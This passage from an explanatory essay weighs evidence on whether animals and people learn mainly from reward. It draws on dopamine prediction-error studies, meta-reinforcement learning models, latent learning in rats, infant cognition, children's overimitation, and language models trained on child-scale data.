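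In a related 2022 study, Kumar and colleagues also trained agents to predict representations of people's written descriptions of the grids. These agents behaved more like people, so at least in this task, the more human-like strategy came from adding human language to the reward.

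## Evidence from the brain's reward system

Different kinds of learning can produce similar behaviour, so the claim that people learn by reinforcement also needs evidence about how the brain learns. If reward trains people roughly as it trains a network, the brain should contain a signal that works like reward, and that signal should change the connections that control behaviour. The best candidate is dopamine, which dips when a zebra finch seems to hear itself sing a wrong note.

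### The reward prediction error

In the game with four drifting options, the prediction error was the reward minus the option's stored value. Outside such games, good news often arrives well before the reward does. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly uses a version called the *temporal-difference error*, which also counts changes in what the learner expects:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V is the return the learner expects from a situation, and γ is the usual discount. As before, the learner then adds α times the error to V(now).

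Suppose a monkey hears a tone at unpredictable times, and juice worth 1 follows one step later. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5. On the first trial the monkey expects nothing, so the juice produces an error of 1, and the tone's value rises from 0 to 0.5. On the second trial the tone itself produces an error of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, because the monkey's prospects have just improved. The juice then produces an error of only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which raises the tone's value to 0.75. With more trials, the error moves from the juice to the tone:

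| Trial | Error at the tone | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| After many trials | 0.9 | 0 |
| After many trials, but with no juice | 0.9 | −1 |

Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded almost exactly this pattern from dopamine neurons in monkeys in the 1990s. The neurons fired a burst when juice came unexpectedly. Once a monkey had learned that a signal predicted juice, they fired at the signal and no longer at the juice. If the juice then did not come, they briefly went quiet.

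The signal can also cause learning. Once rats have learned that a tone predicts sugar, they usually learn little about a light that comes on with the tone, because the sugar no longer surprises them. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated dopamine neurons as the sugar arrived, and the rats then learned about the light.

Dopamine neurons respond to how much an animal wants a reward as well as to its size, so the brain determines how rewarding a given amount is. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* compares two gambles that both average 0.65 ml of juice: an even chance of 0.5 or 0.8 ml, and an even chance of 0.1 or 1.2 ml. A simulated learner given an animal's dopamine responses as input came to value the second gamble more highly, matching the animal's own choices.

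Part of this machinery seems to be innate. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reports on mouse experiments by Naoshige Uchida's team at Harvard. The team stimulated neurons in the striatum, the main target of dopamine. These neurons become more active when the animal expects a reward. The dopamine neurons responded with a burst and then, slightly later, a dip. A burst reflecting the present value, minus a dip reflecting the value a moment earlier, is roughly γV(next) − V(now). Untrained mice showed the same response. The team had measured the mice's facial expressions, and Kauê Costa, a psychologist who was not involved, told Mesa that the case would be stronger if they had shown that the stimulation changes what mice choose.

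This is one of the closest matches neuroscience has found between an algorithm and a part of the brain. But it shows only that the brain contains a reward-learning circuit, while the claim about humans requires that circuit to have trained nearly everything else in the brain.

### Several predictions and a second signal

In the textbook account, the striatum stores the average reward to expect. *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning* (Lowet, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that it also stores how much the reward varies. Thirsty mice learned that some smells meant 4 microlitres of water, others meant an even chance of 2 or 6, and others meant none. The mice licked equally in anticipation of the fixed and variable rewards. But in recordings of almost 14,000 neurons, activity differed more between a smell that predicted the fixed reward and one that predicted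 the variable reward than between two smells that predicted the same rewards.

A small change to the usual learning rule could produce this. If one group of neurons learns at a rate of 0.3 from good surprises and 0.1 from bad ones, its prediction V for the variable smell settles where the two effects balance, at 0.3 × (6 − V) = 0.1 × (V − 2), which gives V = 5. A group with the two rates swapped settles at 3, and both groups settle at 4 for the fixed smell. The gap between the two groups' predictions therefore measures the risk. Lowet and colleagues found that two classes of striatal neuron are biased in these opposite directions. When they destroyed the dopamine inputs, the coding of variance became disorganised but the coding of the average survived, which counts slightly against the idea that dopamine maintains the average.

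These findings do little to weaken the hypothesis. The mouse still gets one reward per trial but makes several predictions about it, and artificial agents that do the same often learn better.

A second dopamine signal is harder to reconcile with learning from reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly high or mostly low. Dopamine at the tail of the striatum rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded hemisphere. This signal didn't respond when the reward was larger or smaller than expected. It shrank as the mice learned the task and grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced one of the sounds.

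Greenstreet and colleagues interpret this as an *action prediction error*, the difference between what the animal does and what it was likely to do. If a mouse has gone left after a sound 60% of the time and goes left again, the error is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, whether or not it finds water. The error strengthens the link between the sound and the movement. When the researchers boosted this dopamine during certain choices, the mice gradually became more likely to repeat them. The boost didn't affect the choice on that trial, so it seems to have worked through learning rather than by pushing the mouse to one side.

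In Greenstreet and colleagues' simulations, a learner with only this signal chose at random and never improved. A learner with both signals learned faster than one with the reward signal alone, because repetition reinforced choices that reward had already begun to favour. In experiments with real mice, shutting down the tail of the striatum had little effect until the mice were choosing correctly about 65% of the time. This repetition signal looks like the physical counterpart of the habit that Collins inferred from people's errors.

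The habit circuit has its own learning signal, so it counts as a module, and the mouse's brain is not one network trained by one reward. But the circuit has no separate goal. It copies what another circuit has learned from reward, much as AlphaZero's network learns to imitate its own search. A defender of the hypothesis could reasonably call this an efficient way to store what has been learned from reward, but could not say that the brain is trained only by reward.

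### Rival accounts of dopamine

Some neuroscientists doubt that dopamine signals a reward prediction error. In Vijay Namboodiri's theory, ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), an animal looks back from an important event, such as a reward, to work out which recent events tend to come before it. In this theory, dopamine marks events that seem to be causes worth learning about.

The two theories differ on the order in which dopamine responses develop. The standard theory predicts that the dip at a missing reward should appear along with the burst at the cue, since both depend on the cue's value. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* found that the cue response emerged after about 25 trials in which the reward was left out, and the dip only after about 107. ANCCR predicts such a delay, because a missing reward isn't meaningful to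 the animal until it has learned that the cue leads to one. According to the paper, a modified standard theory, in which animals learn that a reward is coming before they learn when, might also explain the result.

Other evidence supports the standard theory. Suppose that a tone predicts juice, and the experimenter starts giving extra juice at other times. The tone then precedes a smaller share of the juice, whether or not a second cue announces the extra juice. A purely backward-looking learner should therefore lose the same amount of interest in the tone in both cases. A team led by Qian found a greater loss when nothing announced the extra juice. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that animals may treat the two cues as versions of one cue, in which case announced juice still supports the link between cues and juice. That is possible, but it adds an assumption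 to ANCCR.

This dispute matters less for the hypothesis than its intensity suggests, because both theories describe how animals learn from rewards. A finding by Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, matters more. They recorded dopamine while rats learned that one neutral cue followed another, before either cue was linked to food, and found that dopamine tracked errors in these predictions too. If dopamine signals prediction errors in general, then the brain's best-known reward signal is partly a signal for learning by prediction, and evidence about dopamine supports that kind of learning as well as learning from reward.

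### Reward-trained networks that resemble cortex

The strongest evidence for the hypothesis comes from artificial networks that learn laboratory tasks by reward and come to resemble the brains of animals that learned the same tasks. *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks* (Song, Yang and Wang, 2017) trained networks that started with random weights. In one task, the network had to watch noisy evidence, wait for a signal and then answer "left" or "right". It earned 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for answering too soon. It reached the target accuracy in about 7,000 trials, and some of its units ramped up their activity with the evidence, as neurons do in monkeys.

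A harder version of the task sometimes offered a safe option worth 0.7. Taking it is the better choice only if the chance of answering correctly is below 70%, and the input doesn't give that chance. Like monkeys, the network took the safe option more often when the evidence was weak or brief, and it was more accurate when it declined the offer than on trials with no offer. The higher accuracy suggests that it was using something like confidence in that particular answer.

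Song and colleagues also trained a network to choose between amounts of two "juices". Among the active units in the part that predicts reward, roughly 60% responded to the value of one of the offers, 20% to the value of the chosen juice and 20% to the choice itself. Nobody had designed the units to fall into these three types, which researchers had already found among neurons in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes.

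However, each task had its own network, and each network had two parts, one that chose actions and one that learned to predict reward. The second part counts as a module, though on some of the simpler tasks a plain readout from the first part did almost as well. Song and colleagues also say that their method of adjusting the weights isn't biologically plausible. Their results show that reward is enough to produce these patterns, but not how a brain would learn to produce them.

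### A learner trained by dopamine

*Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick, 2018) proposes that dopamine slowly trains the connections of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, until that region can learn by itself through its activity. This would be the same kind of in-context adaptation seen in AdA and the two-armed bandit tasks.

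Their model is a recurrent network that receives its last action and last reward along with what it sees. A reward prediction error, standing in for dopamine, adjusts its weights over many related tasks. Wang and colleagues then froze the weights and gave it versions of six well-known experiments:

| Experiment | What animals or people do | What the frozen network did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two targets whose payoffs shift | Monkeys divide their choices in proportion to the payoffs, and prefrontal neurons track recent actions and rewards | Divided its choices similarly, with units that track the same things |
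| A bandit with calm and changeable periods | People learn faster in changeable periods | Also learned faster then; about 37% of its units tracked how changeable things were |
| Two targets that swap roles | After one target changes, dopamine responses to the other change too | The prediction error showed the same inference |
| A two-step choice | People and rats take account of which action usually leads where | Did the same |
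| New pairs of objects, one hiding food | Experienced monkeys need one try per pair | Needed one try per pair |
| Artificial changes to dopamine | Rats shift their preferences | Shifted its preferences |

The most surprising result comes from the two-step choice. Suppose action A leads to room 1 on 80% of tries and to room 2 on the rest, while action B does the reverse. A player chooses A, happens to land in room 2 and finds a reward. A learner that simply strengthens rewarded actions will choose A again, but one that uses the probabilities of reaching each room will switch to B, which usually leads to room 2. The network switched to B. It had learned from reward to behave as if it had a model of the task, although the rule that trained it only strengthens rewarded actions.

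The last experiment suggests another way to interpret many older ones. When extra dopamine changes a rat's choices, the usual explanation is that it altered connections between neurons. In the model the weights couldn't change, so the added signal worked as information that the lever was better than expected.

This evidence is also limited because Wang and colleagues used the same network design throughout but trained a new network for each experiment. In the task with pairs of objects, only 14 of 50 networks reached top performance, and the published curve averages those 14. They also trained the networks on the laboratory task itself, or close relatives of it, whereas people come to the task with a lifetime of other experience.

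A fairly direct test has since supported the theory. In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) had mice lick left or right for water while the better side changed every 60 to 80 trials. Over weeks, the mice got better at following the changes. The researchers used light to block a molecule that neurons need to strengthen their connections, only in orbitofrontal cortex and only after each choice. Mice treated from the start improved more slowly over the sessions. In mice that had already mastered the task, the same treatment didn't impair learning from one trial to the next, though switching off the whole area did. We would expect this if slow changes in connections produce a network that can then learn quickly through changes in its activity. Fast changes in connections in another region, or through another molecule, could still contribute.

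The artificial networks in this study didn't behave exactly like the mice. Water stayed at a spout until the mouse collected it, so a side that the mouse had neglected became more likely to have water. The networks learned to exploit this by alternating between the spouts, but the mice didn't. As in the comparisons with people, the networks trained on reward were more rational than the animals.

*Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* (Sun, Comrie and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar change in four rats that foraged in three patches. Staying in a patch made its rewards rarer, and leaving let them recover. At first the rats tended to stay until the rewards ran out. Later they would leave a good patch straight after a reward, visit a poorer one briefly and come back. Early on, activity in their prefrontal cortex moved in opposite directions after a reward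 and after a disappointment. Later it moved towards leaving in both cases, as though the rule that patches run down and recover now mattered more than the latest result.

These studies make it plausible that a large part of the mammalian brain learns to learn through reward. They all use food, water, juice or points as rewards, on tasks that the experimenters chose, and they provide little evidence about what else an animal wants.

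### Where the reward comes from

The simulated networks received their reward from a line of code, but a brain has to compute its own. Nathaniel Daw, a neuroscientist at Princeton, told Mesa that how it does so is still unclear. Steven Byrnes, who posed the songbird problem, made a detailed proposal in a 2022 series of essays. He divides the brain into a *learning subsystem* and a *steering subsystem*. The learning subsystem, which he estimates makes up about 96% of the brain, includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum and starts with almost no useful knowledge. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and evolution has largely fixed what it does.

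The steering subsystem supplies the rewards. It receives signals from the body, so it can reward sugar and punish pain. It also has crude senses of its own, which may detect a face or something scuttling. The steering subsystem trains many separate predictors in the learning subsystem. For example, one might learn which thoughts come before salivation, and another might learn which thoughts come before a racing heart. The steering subsystem can then respond to thoughts about food as well as to food itself.

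A 2013 experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge shows why this is useful. Rats learned that one lever signalled a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and they kept away from it. The researchers then gave the rats drugs that made their bodies short of salt for the first time in their lives. The rats went eagerly to the lever before they had tasted salt in this state. A stored value for the lever would still have been negative. A prediction of salt, combined with an innate rule that salt is good when the body lacks it, gives the right value immediately.

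Social rewards are harder to explain. The tongue has receptors for sugar, but no organ detects that a friend is disappointed, and the neurons that represent the friend differ between brains. Byrnes tentatively suggests that thinking about another person's feelings faintly activates the predictors that one's own feelings have trained. The steering subsystem could then combine this signal with evidence that another person is involved to produce a reward or punishment. The evidence for simpler social drives is firmer. In 2025 Ding Liu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues described neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that are active while a mouse is isolated, and others that are active when it rejoins its companions, so the need for company seems to work rather like thirst.

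Such a reward function fits the hypothesis better than it fits the view that knowledge is innate, since Byrnes thinks people are born with wants and have to learn nearly everything else. But it gives considerable support to those who doubt that one signal is enough, because each predictor has its own. Byrnes also thinks the cortex learns its model of the world mainly by predicting what it will sense, which partly supports those who emphasise prediction.

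The greater danger is that proposing an innate reward for every human trait would turn the theory back into the copying reward. Two things limit this danger. First, the human genome has about three billion letters, which at two bits each is roughly 750 megabytes, and most of that has nothing to do with behaviour. This is too little to specify what to do in every situation, so an innate reward function has to be fairly compact and most behaviour has to be learned. Second, researchers can look for the proposed rewards in the hypothalamus, as Liu and Dulac's team did, without inferring them from the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

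### Whether reward would produce kindness

If Byrnes is roughly right, a general network trained on some other reward would not turn out kind in the way people are. It might learn to be considerate when that increases its reward, as the Overcooked agent CEC apparently did. The difference would show when helping meant giving something up and nobody would ever find out. Many people still help a stranger then, at least sometimes, but a network rewarded only for dishes served would get no reward for helping.

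Praise and scolding can teach a child kindness only if the child already cares about approval, and the same would apply to an agent. Someone who is indifferent to approval and to other people's pain can grow up in an ordinary family, learn exactly what kindness is, and use that knowledge to manipulate people. Psychopathy is partly heritable, which is some evidence that such people lack innate drives more than teaching, though it doesn't show which drives.

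In a 2025 reply to Silver and Sutton, Byrnes argued that agents trained on rewards like the ones they propose would be callous by default. This seems likely for an agent that starts from random weights, but is less clear for one that first learned from human text, since it can pick up kind behaviour by imitation. Human social rewards might work better for an agent trained from scratch, but nobody yet knows how to specify them.

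### Six researchers' estimates

In January 2026, a series of online debates about reinforcement learning and the brain that Hadi Vafaii organised at Berkeley ended with all six speakers estimating how much of biological behaviour standard reinforcement learning explains. According to the series' website, Sensorimotor AI, Eli Sennesh and Fritz Sommer said 10%, Anne Collins 10 to 20%, Niels Leadholm 20% and Tom Ringstrom 20 to 30%. Even Adam Lowet, who was there to defend reinforcement learning, roughly agreed with the lower figures.

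It isn't obvious what these percentages measure, so the reasons behind them are more informative than the numbers. For example, if a child learns to see by prediction and to reach for things by reward, there is no fact about what share of picking up a cup is due to each.

Lowet noted that the basal ganglia, which include the striatum, take up only 1.5% of the human brain. This is a weak argument, because a small structure can train a much larger one. In Wang's model, a single number, the prediction error, trains the entire network. He also remarked, "I'm not always practicing my tennis serve. Sometimes I'm just walking." But a trained agent that is just walking still uses what it learned from reward. Lowet's point is stronger if much of walking, seeing and reading never depended on reward.

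Sennesh's criticisms are stronger. He argued that the mathematics guarantees only that some reward function fits any coherent behaviour, which doesn't help an experimenter find it. He wants quantities with physical units, such as the energy a foraging animal gains per minute. He also objected that laboratory tasks remove the most interesting decision, which is what to pursue. A thirsty monkey that must look left or right for juice has no real choice about this, and if it does something else, the experimenter may treat that as misbehaviour. Nearly all the evidence for reward learning in the brain comes from such tasks, so it was likely to make reward look important. Lowet replied that nobody has yet designed an experiment that would test Sennesh's questions in animals.

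Collins objected to the term "reinforcement learning" because engineers, psychologists and neuroscientists use it for somewhat different things. A low figure for learning by stored values therefore needn't apply to a context-sensitive network.

Ringstrom made the boldest claim, that reinforcement learning has no chance of explaining how someone decides to move to a new city and start a new career. He also put its contribution to building general AI at about 10%, because he thinks general AI requires inventing "context-sensitive value" and reinforcement learning can't do that. He is wrong if he means valuing the same thing more in some situations than in others, because the ForageWorld agent values water according to its thirst, and Wang's network revalues one target after learning about the other. But if he means adopting an aim that no one supplied, the gap is real, since AdA and similar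 agents pursue the goals they are given.

Even then, "no chance" seems too strong. Someone who moves to a new city may be lonely, bored, short of money or keen to impress her sister, and all of these motives could come from innate drives acting on a detailed picture of the future. A network that could simulate life in the new city, and had learned from reward how such things tend to feel, might choose to move without a separate mechanism for inventing goals. So far this is only a story, and Sennesh complains about explanations like it, in which the rewards are named after the decision is known. There would be evidence for it if an agent with a fixed set of drives, in a world with enough ways to live, took up a long project that its designers hadn't thought of.

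## Learning without reward in animals and children

Animals and children learn a great deal without being given food, water or points for it. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that curiosity or approval was the reward, that the reward training happened long ago, during evolution, or that a reward-seeking learner picks up knowledge because it will help it get rewards later. Any of these may be true, but a theorist can always name a reward after the fact, so a reply is much more convincing if it also predicts something new.

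### Rats that learned a maze without food

In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats through a maze of 14 T-shaped junctions once a day for 17 days, and counted how often each rat entered a blind alley. One group found food at the end every day, and its errors fell steadily. A second group never found food and improved only a little. A third group found no food until day 11, and until then did about as badly as the second. Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a textbook figure drawn from the original data, shows the third group's errors dropping sharply on day 12, after a single meal. These rats soon did at least as well as those fed from the start.

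Psychologists call this *latent learning*. It is hard to reproduce with a learner that only stores a value for each turn. In the simplest version of temporal-difference learning, the first meal raises the value of the last junction, the second meal raises the value of the one before it, and so on, so the effect takes 14 days to reach the first junction. Some refinements spread the credit over the whole run at once, but they also strengthen the wrong turns the rat made on the way.

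A learner can avoid the problem by storing what leads where separately from what is good. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, simulate a learner of this kind. For each action a in place s, it keeps a count M of how often it expects to visit every other place s′ afterwards, with later visits counting for less. The value of the action is then

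Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, s′, a) R(s′)

where R(s′) is the reward in place s′. Suppose one turn leads to the end box in two steps, and the other gets there in four, by way of a blind alley. With γ at 0.9, the counts for the box are 0.9 and 0.729. While the box is empty, both turns are worth 0 and the rat has no reason to prefer either. Once the rat finds food worth 5 there, the turns are immediately worth 4.5 and about 3.6. The learner updates M with a prediction error, but the error concerns places, not reward.

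A common reply is that the unfed rats did get a reward, because the experimenters took them out of the maze when they reached the end. *Tell me why*, a review of research on episodic memory, explains the slight improvement of the never-fed group this way. If this is right, rats removed from random places should learn nothing useful. Menezes and colleagues describe an experiment by Karn and Munn in which rats whose unfed runs ended at the future food site later learned fastest. Rats taken out at arbitrary points learned more slowly, but still faster than rats that hadn't explored the maze. These results only partly support the explanation. The simulated learner shows the same order, because its counts depend on where it has been.

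Textbooks often overstate what latent learning experiments show. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 textbooks and criticised the common claims that these experiments prove reinforcement unnecessary and that only a map in the head can explain the results. Tolman's better-known evidence for such a map came from a separate experiment, in which he blocked a familiar roundabout route to food and offered rats a fan of new paths. Of 53 rats, 19 chose the path that pointed almost straight at the food. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, collected 47 experiments of this kind and found shortcutting above chance in only 17% of them. Rats evidently learn a layout without food, but what they learn may be more like a record of which place leads to which than a view from above.

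The best reply in defence of a general network is that knowing the layout leads to more reward later. A network like AdA, trained across many mazes in which the goal keeps changing, would get more reward if it remembered places that were useless at the time. If this is right, a network whose goal never moved during training would show much less latent learning.

Such learning may need a memory for specific episodes. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues argue in *Latent learning* (2025) that networks mostly fail to store information in their weights in a form that a different task could use. For example, a language model trained on the statement that Plato taught Aristotle may be unable to say who taught Aristotle, though it answers easily if the statement is in its context. Networks did better on many such tests when they had a memory that retrieved the relevant episode, although the researchers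 arranged for the right one to be retrieved. If animals work similarly, damage to the hippocampus, which stores episodes, should impair latent learning. Lampinen and colleagues report that it does in some experiments but not in others.

Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, report a similar effect in language models, but the comparison is doubtful. They trained models on their own answers, right or wrong, with every advantage set to 1. One Llama model's average on six mathematics tests rose from 9.4% to 22.3%. Training with rewards then raised it to 41.3%, compared with 40.6% for a model rewarded throughout. But Tolman's rats were exploring a new maze, whereas the model learned nothing new about the world. Its improvement without rewards looks more like the improvement from random rewards. The final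 gain over models rewarded throughout was also small, between 0.4 and 3.1 points across six models, and most of the largest gain comes from five extra correct answers on two short tests.

### Curiosity as a reward

In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave mice a night of free access to a maze with 63 junctions and 64 dead ends. Ten mice were thirsty and could get drops of water at one dead end. Another ten had unlimited water in their cage and got none in the maze. The thirsty mice spent 47% of the night in the maze and the others 44%, so the mice went in mostly for reasons other than water.

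The thirsty mice learned the way to the water after about ten drops. The route takes six correct decisions, each among three options, so choosing at random would get all six right once in 729 tries. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that the mice learned about a thousand times faster than mice learn standard laboratory tasks with two choices. At least five of the ten mice improved suddenly and began taking long direct routes to the water from distant parts of the maze.

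The mice that got no water kept exploring the maze all night, and simple local rules about which way to turn next explain most of their movements, with no memory of where they had been. This fits poorly with the idea that curiosity rewarded them for exploring. If novelty were the reward, they should have preferred the places they had visited least and lost interest as the maze became familiar. Their exploration looks more like an innate habit than behaviour learned from a novelty reward, although one night may be too short for them to get bored.

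Exploration also prepares mice for dangers they haven't met. *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* reports that mice learned the shortest route to a shelter while exploring, before anything had threatened them. They learned the layout by themselves, but apparently didn't need trial and error to learn which escape route was better. The rats that ran to the salt lever the first time they needed salt behaved similarly.

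Curiosity does better at explaining what infants do when something surprises them. In 2015 Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed 11-month-olds a ball that seemed to pass through a solid wall, or a toy that seemed to float. The infants learned new facts about these objects more readily than about objects that had behaved normally. They also tended to bang the ball and drop the toy, as if testing what had surprised them. A reward for reducing uncertainty predicts this fairly specific pattern. But the infants were surprised only because they already expected walls to be solid, and curiosity doesn't explain where that expectation came from.

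### What infants expect of objects

In 1992 Karen Wynn tested whether five-month-olds can keep track of how many objects are behind a screen. In her first experiment, with 32 infants, some saw a doll on a small stage. A screen then hid the doll, and a hand added a second one behind it. When the screen dropped, there were either two dolls or only one, the other having been removed through a trapdoor. Other infants saw a hand take one doll away from two. Both groups tended to look longer at the wrong number, but the difference was at most a few seconds in looks that lasted roughly ten seconds.

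Infants of this age can barely reach for things, so they have had little chance to learn about hidden dolls through reward. But the result is not very secure. Ann Wakeley and colleagues failed to replicate it in 2000, though a 2017 meta-analysis by Christodoulou and colleagues found a modest effect overall. The infants may also have been keeping track of two particular dolls without any idea of number. They have also had five months of watching the world to learn from.

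Chicks have less chance to learn before they are tested. In 2009 Rosa Rugani, Giorgio Vallortigara and colleagues raised newly hatched chicks with five identical balls, which the chicks treated as companions. A few days later, the chicks watched three balls disappear behind one screen and two behind another, and usually went to the screen that hid three. Their experience was probably too brief and too simple for them to have learned this through reward. The result shows that evolution can build such abilities into a brain, though not that it did so in humans.

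Learning by prediction is now a serious alternative to Elizabeth Spelke's view that infants start with core knowledge of objects. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by 34 young children. The network receives one frame and a random tenth of another from a fraction of a second later, and has to fill in the rest of the later frame. The first frame shows what things look like and the few visible patches show how they have moved, so the network has to learn which parts of a scene move together.

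Researchers can then test what the network has learned by altering its input. If they shift one small patch of a cup, the network predicts that the rest of the cup will move too and the table won't, which picks out the cup as an object. It learned to do this without object labels or rewards. The network judged which of two points was farther away with over 90% accuracy, and almost always predicted correctly what would happen in the next instant when a hand moved an object. A version trained on 132 hours of recordings from a single child did about as well on most tasks, even when it was trained on them only once, in roughly chronological order.

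This is good evidence that a child's visual experience contains enough information to learn a lot about objects without innate knowledge of them. It doesn't show that five-month-olds learn this way, because that child's recordings began at nine months. The designers wrote the procedures that turn the network's predictions into answers. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution could have supplied equivalent procedures, so that people inherit ways of learning and asking questions but not the knowledge. Their tests don't cover object permanence, the understanding that hidden things still exist, which Wynn's task requires. The network doesn't learn the names or uses of things.

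In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) also report that the order of experience can matter. They trained networks on grey, blurred video before sharp colour video, following the way a newborn's vision develops. The networks came to respond to depth somewhat as infants do when faced with an apparent drop.

A defender can reply that seeing well helps an agent get reward, so a reward-seeking network would learn to predict what it sees. As it stands, this reply only redescribes the result, because the networks learned without reward. But the children shaped the networks' training data by choosing where to crawl and what to pick up. Their curiosity may have produced better data than a stationary camera would, and this can be tested.

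### Copying actions that do nothing

In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a prize out of a puzzle box. The demonstrator poked a stick into a hole in the top, which achieved nothing, then used it through an opening in the front to get the prize. When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees usually copied both steps. When it was transparent, the chimpanzees could see that the first step was useless and mostly skipped it, but the children copied that step with both boxes.

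A learner rewarded only with prizes should skip the useless step, as the chimpanzees did, because it wastes time. Children may copy it because they are also rewarded by approval. If so, they should copy more when the person who demonstrated the step is watching, and Mark Nielsen and Cornelia Blank found in 2011 that they do. But approval in the moment can't be the whole explanation, because Derek Lyons and colleagues found in 2007 that children kept copying after they had been told to leave out anything silly, and even when they thought the experiment was over.

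Another reply is that children benefit on average from copying adults faithfully. A child can't tell which steps in preparing a poisonous root make it safe to eat, so a habit of copying every step is useful even if it wastes a few movements. If so, the habit should vary with how children are brought up. The evidence is mixed. Nielsen and Keyan Tomaselli found that children in Kalahari Bushman communities copied useless steps much as Australian children do, but Richard Berl and Barry Hewlett found in 2015 that young Aka children in central Africa rarely copied them.

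Researchers could test this on DeepMind's agents that learned to follow an expert, since nobody seems to have checked whether those agents would copy a visibly useless step. Even if they did, we would still need to explain why chimpanzees, which also grow up among skilled adults, do not. A species difference in social drives is a plausible explanation, but it would mean that an important part of the answer is genetic.

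### Finding words and correcting grammar

Speech has no reliable pauses between words, so a baby has to work out where one word ends and the next begins. In 1996 Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport played eight-month-olds two minutes of synthetic speech made of four invented words, such as "golabu" and "padoti", in random order and without gaps. Within a word, the order of syllables is fixed, so "go" is always followed by "la". After "bu", any of the three other words can begin, each with probability 1/3.

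The babies then heard either whole words or "part-words" that straddled a boundary, such as "bu-pa-do". The 24 babies listened to the words for 6.77 seconds on average and to the part-words for 7.60, so they had noticed the difference. They had learned something about the structure of the speech from two minutes of listening, without any reward. But Elizabeth Johnson and Michael Tyler found in 2010 that babies failed when the invented words differed in length, as real words do. Cotton-top tamarin monkeys passed a similar test, so the ability isn't special to language or to humans.

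The finding that babies learn patterns fits learning by prediction so directly that reward seems unnecessary to explain it. Saying that noticing patterns is its own reward adds nothing to the finding.

Noam Chomsky's 1959 review of B. F. Skinner's *Verbal Behavior* made a broader case against reward. Chomsky complained that Skinner could invent a reinforcement for any remark. He also denied that children need adults to shape their speech carefully, since an immigrant's child may pick up a second language in the street from other children. This is still a problem if reward is supposed to teach the grammar. Chomsky added that people constantly produce and understand new sentences, but that is less of a problem for a general network than it was for Skinner, because networks can generalise to new sentences too.

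In 1970, Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon studied recordings of three American children to see whether parents taught grammar through approval and disapproval. They found that parents responded mainly to whether what the children said was true. One mother agreed when her daughter said of her, "He a girl". If this approval shaped how children speak, they should grow up truthful but ungrammatical. Brown observed that roughly the opposite happens.

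Later studies found subtler feedback. In 1984 Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues reported that mothers repeated about 21% of two-year-olds' ungrammatical sentences, often in corrected form, compared with 12% of their grammatical ones. If a child thinks a sentence is equally likely to be right or wrong, one repetition raises the probability that it is wrong only to 21/(21 + 12), or about 64%. Gary Marcus calculated in 1993 that a child would have to say the same wrong sentence more than 85 times to be confident of the error from feedback this noisy. In 2003 Michelle Chouinard and Eve Clark argued that parents reformulate mistakes more often than these rates suggest, and that children notice the reformulations.

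When an adult corrects a child's sentence, the correction is mostly an example of what an adult would have said, not a reward. A predictive learner needs such examples. Children also learn to say "went" instead of "goed", even though everyone understood "goed". This counts against the better defence of reward learning, which is that being understood is rewarding. If that were the reward, children should first fix the errors that cause misunderstandings.

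### Models trained on a child's share of language

Language models show that a network without innate grammar can learn grammar by prediction, but they usually need far more text than a child hears. The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition to train models on roughly human amounts of language. Its larger standard track allows 100 million words, while DeepSeek's base model trained on about 150,000 times as many tokens. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) also describes a smaller track with 10 million words and a new one in English, Dutch and Chinese.

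*Baby Scale* trains models on what individual children heard between the ages of 6 and 36 months. The probabilities that the models gave to words correlated with how well the children had learned those words. This suggests that some properties of speech to children affect both models and children, but not that they learn in the same way. However, *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites work in which speech addressed to children did not consistently improve grammar learning in English, French or German.

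A model trained only on transcripts also doesn't learn what the words refer to. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from one child's head camera. It learned to match words such as "ball" to pictures, choosing the right picture out of four about 62% of the time. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) uses 138 hours from three infants. But children use more than what appears on camera when a word is spoken. If a child sees a cup and an unfamiliar gadget and someone asks her for "the dax", she will usually hand over the gadget. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026) points out that the standard tests of child-scale models mainly cover grammar and comprehension, and leave out this sort of reasoning about what a speaker means.

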